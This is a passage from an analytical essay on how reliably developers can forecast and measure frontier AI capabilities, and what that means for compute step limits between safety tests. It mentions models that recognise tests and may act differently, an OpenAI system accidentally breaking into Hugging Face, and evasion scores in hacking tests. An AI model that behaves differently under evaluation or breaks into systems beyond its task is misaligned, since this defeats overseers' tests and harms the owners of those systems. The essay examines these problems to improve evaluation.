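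METR's January update shows how much the estimate of the recent doubling time depends on the set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days (interval 129 to 211) with the old set and 131 days with the new one. The estimates for the whole record barely changed.

The ECI's units are also a problem. A rise from 130 to 140 counts as the same gain as a rise from 150 to 160 because of the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. Whether progress on the index follows a straight line or bends therefore depends partly on the formula.

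Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem with time horizon, which measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models, and the new fit predicted held-out results better. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw a model's time horizon rise from 4 minutes to 15 could mistake a small improvement for a large one.

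Some records don't keep a consistent unit. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence, found that new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed. Many of the repeated observations also came from a few sources, so trend lines that agree may share the same errors.

### Expert forecasts

Experts can consider factors that a trend line omits, such as a new training method they expect to work. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of their forecast.

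Steinhardt reviewed the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Two of the four outcomes were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best score on MMLU was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. The forecasters overestimated progress only on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation. Steinhardt's own expectations for progress had been even lower than theirs. Minerva was an existing language model that its developers had trained further on mathematical and scientific text, so the largest miss came partly from a change in training method, as happened later with reasoning models.

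Forecasters in a larger exercise erred in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, to predict AI progress among many other topics. The institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The percentages are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

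| Outcome by mid-2025 | AI and other specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Four related questions are a small sample, and three concern benchmarks that companies were trying hard to beat, so they don't show that experts underestimate every ability. But underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a step limit, and these were largest in mathematics, where progress depended most on new methods. A developer that uses expert judgement should therefore raise the upper end of the range instead of treating the median as a safe guess.

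### Months and multiples of compute

Experts and trend lines usually give forecasts for a date, while a step limit is a multiple of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the step S that a developer takes in t months is

S = g^(t/12)

and the time it takes to make a step of a given size is

t = 12 · log S / log g

The table uses Anson Ho's best guess for g, 50x a year, and the ends of the range from 10x to 250x.

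| Growth in effective compute per year | Step in 3 months | Step in 6 months | Time for a 4x step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 7.2 months |
| 50x | 2.7x | 7.1x | 4.3 months |
| 250x | 4.0x | 15.8x | 3.0 months |

A record of accurate forecasts up to six months ahead could thus support a compute step of 3x or of almost 16x. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit, found that public records seldom link a model's scores to its compute, so outsiders can rarely tell which step size applies. The developer can convert months to compute more accurately using its own data.

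If growth changes speed, the developer has to multiply together the growth factors for each period. Suppose effective compute grows at 50x a year for three months, and then AI systems that help with research make it double twice as often. It would grow 2.7x in the first three months and 7.1x in the next three, for a total of 19x. At the old rate, it would have grown 7.1x over the full six months. A developer that has only shown it can forecast over 7.1x growth would reach that limit after four and a half months. If it kept testing every six months, it would go well past its forecast range while still following its own schedule.

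Whether the range should be fixed in months or in compute depends on where the errors come from. Errors from extending a curve to larger models grow with the increase in compute, however long that increase takes. New methods that arrive over time can also cause errors, because the developer may not know how much effective compute a method is equivalent to until it has tested a model that uses it. Ending the range at a set multiple of compute or after a set number of months, whichever comes first, guards against both kinds of error.

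The same conversions give a rough idea of how precise public trend lines are. Using three families of Meta's models, Ho and colleagues estimated how much extra compute raises their capability score when the recipe stays the same. By their average estimate, the frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year is worth about 26x in effective compute. Estimates from the individual families range from 16x to almost 100x, which is compatible with Ho's later guess of 50x. The conversion is only approximate. It gives 4x to 5x for the non-reasoning models' gain of 6 points a year, which growth in training compute alone would account for, leaving no contribution from better methods.

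On these figures, the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval was already 3.4x to 3.9x above the trend in June 2026, before any extrapolation, and will be 5x to 6x above it in January 2027. METR's factor of two in time horizon corresponds to about 4x. A 4x step is therefore about the smallest that either record can reliably detect. To predict the effect of such a step, a developer needs more precise evidence, such as its own training data and repeated tests of the particular ability.

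## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records show

OpenAI and Anthropic know what went into each of their models, and they can measure a model's loss before post-training begins. In late 2026, both published some of this information.

### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. He conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code. The team that built GPT-4.5 had already used private code this way, according to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company. Keeping that code out of the training text avoids the contamination that affects public benchmarks.

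The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then barely changed for years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was an exception, but it was also a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and a later model reached about 0.76, according to overfeed.news.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in an analysis for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026, where the lines meet, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Another fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take 3.6 years at the first rate and six months at the second. The fit excludes one internal OpenAI model.

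Someone extending the first line from February to mid-November 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02, but on the second line it falls by about 0.12. The difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

That would be a failure to extrapolate over time, not the failure of a scaling law. OpenAI may well have predicted the loss of each 2026 model from small trial runs, as it did for GPT-4. The trend over time would still have bent if the company suddenly used more compute or better methods. Pachocki's chart plots 13 losses against date and includes no forecasts. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Outsiders would need the compute to work out how large each step was, and OpenAI's earlier predictions to tell how the error grew with the size of the step.

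### Doubts about the acceleration

The figure of seven times is inexact. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's full range as four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Two joined lines have four adjustable numbers (a starting height, two slopes and the date of the bend), and about a dozen models are few data points for estimating them. The first slope also averages two very different periods. A fall of 0.022 a year over the three or four years before the bend totals 0.07 to 0.09, about the same as the single drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

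The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. Changes that affect only some models are more worrying than the small sample. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult file would raise all the losses together, and much of the error would cancel when comparing models.

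One such change is to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not allow for this. Suppose a model's losses on the tokens of a file add up to 270. If the tokenizer divides the file into 300 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides it into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 1.00. In this invented example, the switch alone raises the loss by more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such a switch could have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the later acceleration look sharper. It couldn't explain the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

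The mix of training text could matter too. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in that mix. A model trained on more code will usually predict OpenAI's code better, even if it improves much less at everything else.

The best evidence that the acceleration is at least partly real comes from Anthropic, which published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss, measured on different text from OpenAI's, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be clearer at OpenAI partly because its loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. For both accelerations to be artifacts, the two companies would have needed separate measurement faults in the same year. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but neither record shows how large it is.

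The cause of the bend is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argues that it matches what was already publicly known. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problems and could use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime for one or more larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The writer doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

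If the account is right, the acceleration is partly a catch-up and may slow down, and much of the step in effective compute came from better methods. If methods improve by 3x a year, putting two years of improvements into a single model raises effective compute 9x before any increase in hardware. OpenAI's researchers would know they were combining many changes, though they might not have tested all of them together at full scale.

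### What to expect at a loss of 0.70

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he predicted further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, without saying which ones.

At a loss of 0.76, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token is 47%. In the predicted window, this probability reaches 50%, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. There is no known reason why abilities should appear at that point.

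The prediction combines a forecast of loss with a forecast of abilities, and the loss forecast is much easier to check. Starting from 0.76, a model improving at METR's recent rate would enter the window after about five months and leave it after six. At the rate before 2026, reaching the window would take roughly three years. If the recent rate is between four and ten times the old one, as METR's range allows, the middle of the window is four to ten months away. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, and such advances would bring the date forward. All of these estimates could be wrong, but anyone with access to the losses could measure the error.

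Nobody could score the second half of the prediction in the same way, because it doesn't specify a test or a level of performance. Almost any impressive result from the next model would seem to confirm it. The evidence for it is a kind of base rate. The fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would be as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which brought many new abilities, and the earlier fall to 0.76 came with the results in mathematics. But there have only been a few falls of that size, and a safety team that knows something important tends to follow still doesn't know whether to prepare for better mathematics, hacking or deception.

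A developer could still use the loss forecast to set a deadline. If it expects to reach a loss of 0.70 in five months, it should have its tests for dangerous abilities ready by then, with a predicted score registered for each.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve together with the company's trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Techkoll's account of his article, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the index but barely changed loss, and Kaplan concludes that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable.

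Lorica singles out OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on the index at roughly equal loss. That 22-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI's own table gives o3 a score of 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so the true gap may be closer to 20.

The reasoning models that set new records have gained about 14 points a year, so 20 to 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. If effective compute grows 50x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, that is a step of 270x to 470x. This conversion is very rough, but a developer that used loss to measure the step from GPT-4o to o3 would have recorded about 1x, and under almost any limit it would have gone ahead without further checks.

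OpenAI calculates the loss before post-training, and Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity either. Comparing two models with the same loss is therefore close to an experiment on the effects of everything that happens after pretraining.

The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate here, however. Epoch AI points out that several changes arrived within a few months of one another in 2024: developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let the models use more computation for each answer. A forecaster predicting the next gain has to know how much each change contributed, because a company can increase them at different speeds. Computation per answer can even change after training, when no training limit applies.

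The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one that METR maintains shows a bend then. On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write at length, so they reflect this skill as well as the one the loss measures. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

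An invented example shows how this could produce a straight line. Suppose that in 2025 better use of output tokens added 12 points to a company's index score and pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 the contributions were reversed. The score would rise by 14 points in both years, but the loss would barely change in 2025 and fall steeply in 2026. A forecaster couldn't detect this shift from the index alone, and would wrongly expect a leap in ability in 2026 from the loss alone.

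METR calls the explanation a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test it by limiting all the models to short answers. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should then bend at about the same time as the loss. Until someone runs this test, a developer has little basis for converting a forecast of loss into a forecast of general ability, let alone of a particular danger. The developer would also need a forecast of the gains after pretraining, which neither company's published records contain.

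Anthropic and OpenAI measured their models' losses on different text, so their records can't be combined by laying one curve over the other. The same model might have a loss of 0.8 on computer code, where brackets and variable names repeat constantly, and 1.8 on a collection of essays. A lower curve therefore doesn't show that a company had the better model.

Comparing the slopes is also risky, because an equal improvement can lower the loss by different amounts on different text. The timing of a bend is easier to compare. To compare the loss levels, both companies would have to test their models on the same held-out text and divide the total loss by the number of characters, so that differences between their tokenizers didn't affect the result.

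### The exploit skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found continued improvement on single hacking challenges but a much larger gain on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

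In June, Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* for Epoch AI. According to the summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws, because both the number of flaws reported and spending on the search had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing other organisations' software.

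Seven months is a large deviation from the trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a record-setting model can be about four months above the trend and still fall inside Epoch AI's 90% interval. At 50x growth a year, seven months of progress corresponds to about 10x in effective compute, so the deviation alone was larger than a 4x step. A developer that had used the trend to predict when exploit skills would reach a given level would not have had its safeguards ready in time.

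Yet the comparison is with a fitted line, not a prediction made before the model existed. An exploit score also depends on fewer tests than a general index does, so models probably scatter more widely around its trend. And Epoch AI chose this model and this subject because Anthropic had announced a leap. Suppose researchers track 20 combinations of model and skill, each with a 5% chance of being this far ahead. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one will be this far ahead is 64%, even if every trend is sound. The case is good evidence that one dangerous skill can run well ahead of its trend, but it can't show how often this happens.

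### Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in.

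AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is above 76%.

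The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate evaluation in which the change from GPT-5.6 Sol looks far more gradual. Average success on individual tasks rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular did not find that GPT-6 Astra could successfully attack fully hardened targets.

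Part of this difference may come from errors compounding over a long task, as in the earlier 50-token example. If an attack needed 30 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 99% would raise overall success from less than 1% to 74%. Real attacks are not chains of independent steps, and Irregular's tasks are not the stages of AISI's network, but moderate gains on the parts can plausibly turn constant failure into constant success. The evasion result may also matter, because being poor at avoiding detection does not hurt a model on an unmonitored network but could make it do much worse on one with active defenders.

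*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the network to last "for a lot longer". The news agency AFP wrote that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, Geo News, 2026). AISI's experts underestimated progress, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong, but their expectations came without a date or a probability. If they had given a solution by December a 20% chance, its happening would be compatible with good judgement, since a fifth of such events should occur, but it would be much harder to excuse if they had given it 1%.

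Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The warning gave OpenAI time to prepare for release, but it came from testing a model that already existed, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI could have predicted the ability before training.

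An event can also alarm the public without contradicting any forecast. In 2026, an OpenAI system accidentally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) argued that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. But Barry wrote this after the event, when it is easier to pick out the evidence that supported the right prediction. A forecast registered beforehand would have shown whether the system's ability was unexpected or only the accident was.

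The Zero Energy result supports a narrower conclusion about step limits, whatever anyone expected: one model's constant failure didn't guarantee that its successor would fail. The size of the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is not public, so developers can't tell from the result whether a smaller step would have produced a model that succeeded only some of the time. AISI could find out if it could test intermediate versions.

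Building the network for the test also took experts five months, Faisal reports. If effective compute grows 50x a year, it grows about 5x in five months, so a developer that scales up in 4x steps could finish its next model before evaluators finished building the test for it.

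## How well tests measure the model that already exists

A forecast of the next model's abilities starts from a score for the current model and adds an expected gain. Any error in the starting score carries over in full to the forecast, and extrapolation adds further error. In the earlier worked example, a measurement error of 4 points cut the permitted step from 6x to 4.4x.

That example assumed the score was as likely to be too high as too low. Contaminated benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, but in tests of dangerous abilities the greater worry is under-elicitation, in which evaluators fail to bring out the model's best performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends treating the measured level of a dangerous ability as a lower bound.

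If tests understate each new model's capabilities by more than the last, the developer will underestimate both the current model and how fast its models are improving. Suppose the tests understate the previous model by 5 points and the current one by 10. A measured gain of 6 points would then be a true gain of 11. If the shortfall were the same for every model, the forecast would still be too low, but the trend would be right.

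### Gains without a new training run

Users and developers can raise a finished model's scores in many ways. A user can ask it to reason step by step, give it a web browser, or write software that helps it plan and check its work. A developer can generate many answers and select the best, or fine-tune the model on well-chosen examples.

Davidson and colleagues compared such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the same score, divided by the compute used to train the model. In one case they reviewed, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem, and another copy, fine-tuned to judge solutions, picked one. Together they beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 26x.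 Fine-tuning the judge took about 0.05% of the original training compute.

Most of the improvements in the 2023 review were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training run, although some improvements required up to 200 times as much compute per answer. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results, and inventors of a technique may choose benchmarks that suit it. A gain can also look very large on a benchmark where extra training compute barely helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, a simple curve implied a 6-fold gain on grade-school problems and a 1.2-million-fold gain on the MATH benchmark.

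Since those estimates were made, companies have built step-by-step reasoning into training itself. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then estimated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including Anthropic's, the gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

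Part of the gain came from reasoning training and part from letting the models write more before answering. The two contributed about equally for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since the factors multiply, a 10x gain split equally is about 3.2x from each. The equal split depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an older model with added reasoning training. The gains also varied by subject. Mathematics improved a great deal, while about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

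A developer can't assume that separate techniques will give their full gains when combined. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model. The original model scored 65.1 on average. Further training raised this to 71.9, and a method that used about four times as much computation per answer raised the original model's score to 71.2. These two gains add up to 12.9 points, but using both together raised the score by only 8.8.

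It is also hard to predict which tasks will benefit from post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs on up to 1,532 competition maths problems, using two small base models. Among the rarely solved problems, runs from the same base model mostly improved the same ones. But information available before post-training, such as how often the base model solved a problem, accounted for only 30% of the explainable variation in gains for one model and 24% for the other. The gains of an existing post-trained model from another family were a better guide. An evaluator who wants to know which abilities are just out of reach should therefore try some post-training instead of relying on the base model's scores.

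*No Second Run* (2026) reports the same problem with checkpoints from the middle of a training run. Tests of the base model alone did not fully capture its potential and could have led the developers to stop training too early, so they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. A safety team that relied on tests of the base model alone could let a run continue for too long.

### More computation for each answer

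In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on the computation that evaluators allow. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens per attempt than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average score gain from extending the usual token budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
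|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread around the two largest averages was almost as large as the averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual computation budgets for the software engineering tests are already large, so the small gains there don't mean that computation is unimportant.

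On 71 individual hacking challenges, all ten models the researchers examined were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. A developer that stopped either test earlier would have recorded lower scores for those models.

The shortfall also seems to be growing. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as they were given more computation. An evaluator who gives every generation the same small amount of computation may therefore underestimate how fast models are improving, as in the invented example above. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores against computation and comparing generations over the same wide range of computation.

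Repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they did not. Which condition is more realistic depends on the danger being tested for. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, while a novice in a laboratory may not. The techniques were also deliberately simple, so a determined user might do better.

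### Under-elicitation at Anthropic in 2024

Anthropic had said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation in one of its assessments was low. In a public discussion in 2024, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, said more precisely that there had been significant under-elicitation. However, the team member said the model was far enough below the thresholds that it was unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

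The reply is reasonable, because a shortfall of 10 points matters little when the threshold is 40 points away. But it requires evaluators to estimate how much performance they have failed to find. Anthropic's teams had tried to do this for Claude 3 Opus. They guessed that with three more months of work on elicitation, and no further pretraining, the model would have a 30% chance of passing the company's warning level for autonomous action. They also guessed a 30% chance of passing at least one warning level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for hacking.

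An employee who contributed to these guesses cautioned that they partly reflected uncertainty about which tests the company would use next. The warning levels were also below those Anthropic considered dangerous. Still, a 30% chance of reaching a warning level within three months, without a larger model, is too high for a developer to ignore when planning its next step.

Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it. A developer therefore has to decide how much effort its tests should represent. For example, they could represent what a criminal group that has stolen the model would have the resources to do.

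The distance to a threshold can be as unclear as the shortfall. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology in 2026, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, nobody can calculate whether the remaining distance is large enough to cover under-elicitation.

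### Tests that run out of difficulty

Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score is weak evidence of how much more it could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks and the model could do nearly all of them. At the recent doubling time of 131 days, the interval covers almost 16 months of progress, and its upper end is more than ten months ahead of the central estimate.

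In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. If her uncertainty was log-normal, her 95% range would have spanned a factor of about 10. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12, so the measurement of an existing model was at least as uncertain as her forecast of the best model almost a year ahead.

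Part of the uncertainty comes from METR's measure of task difficulty, which is how long people take to complete each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating those times as exact. The uncertainty intervals for time horizons widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so it is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. A developer needs both estimates to work out how soon its models will reach a fixed threshold.

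METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Harder tasks let the tests measure more capable models, but the figures for how long people would take on long tasks are more often guesses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

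A test can also be too hard to be informative, because every model scores near the bottom, where the S-curve is flat. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The most useful tests range from tasks the current model can do easily to tasks it can't yet do, so evaluators have to keep adding harder ones as models improve.

### Models that recognise a test

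As models become more capable, they recognise tests more often. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

In audits of its own models, Anthropic examined their internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a significant choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluators therefore can't correct the results for its effect.

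Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to address the problem.

### How much a safety buffer can absorb

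A safety buffer triggers a test's alarm before a model reaches the level developers consider dangerous. Developers can create one by making the test easier to pass. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the alarm went off if the model passed half of the tasks. Even this lenient rule has sampling error. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row.

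Anthropic also designed its warning tests as easier versions of the dangerous tasks. A model that fails the easy version would also fail the hard one, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Under the company's 2024 policy, a pass meant pausing until it had stronger safeguards or a new test showing that the model was still below the dangerous level. Using a new test lets work continue after a false alarm, but it leaves a smaller safety buffer because the new warning threshold is closer to the dangerous level.

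An Anthropic employee described the company's buffer at that time as 6x in effective compute. Suppose that a model narrowly avoids setting off the alarm and is exactly 6x short of the dangerous level. The buffer then has to cover

scaling before the next test × later post-training gain × measurement error

The table leaves out measurement error and uses a 4x step between tests, which was Anthropic's interval at the time. A remaining buffer below 1x means the model has passed the dangerous level.

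| Post-training gain after the test | Buffer left without scaling | Buffer left after a 4x step | Buffer needed for a 4x step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6x | 1.5x | 4x |
| 3.2x | 1.9x | 0.5x | 13x |
| 5x | 1.2x | 0.3x | 20x |
| 10x | 0.6x | 0.15x | 40x |

A gain of 5x, which most of the improvements in the 2023 review exceeded, would use up almost all of the buffer even if the developer never trained a larger model. A gain of 10x, Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models, would take the model past the dangerous level. To cover that gain and a 4x step, the developer would need a buffer of 40x. At Anson Ho's best guess of 50x annual growth in effective compute, that is more than 11 months of progress.

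The table is pessimistic in some respects. The move to reasoning models was an unusually large change, and later gains may be smaller. A developer that includes post-training in effective compute would also reach its 4x limit sooner and test again. But this only works for improvements the developer makes itself. Customers, or anyone who has copied the model's parameters, may find others later without triggering a new test. Gains also vary so much between subjects that a buffer large enough for biology could be too small for hacking.

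Measurement error can matter just as much. By the rough conversion used earlier, in which doubling the time horizon corresponds to about 4x in effective compute, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 30x above the central estimate in effective compute. A developer that defined its threshold by time horizon could lose its whole 6x buffer to this uncertainty, even with perfect elicitation. A model's awareness that it is being tested is even harder to allow for, because nobody has an estimate of its effect that could be converted into compute.

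A developer can also allow for expected post-training gains when it chooses the next step. In the worked example, the model scored 80, the threshold was 100 and each doubling of effective compute added 3 points. If later post-training added the equivalent of 10x effective compute, the score would rise by about 10 points, leaving 10 for scaling and forecast error. The permitted step would fall from 6x to about 2.5x.

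Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need smaller buffers if they monitor how people use a model and can block dangerous improvements. They can do this while the model runs on their own servers. If a developer releases the parameters or someone steals them, the developer can no longer restrict the model, and the buffer has to cover whatever improvements other people find.

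## Evaluation intervals in company policies and official codes

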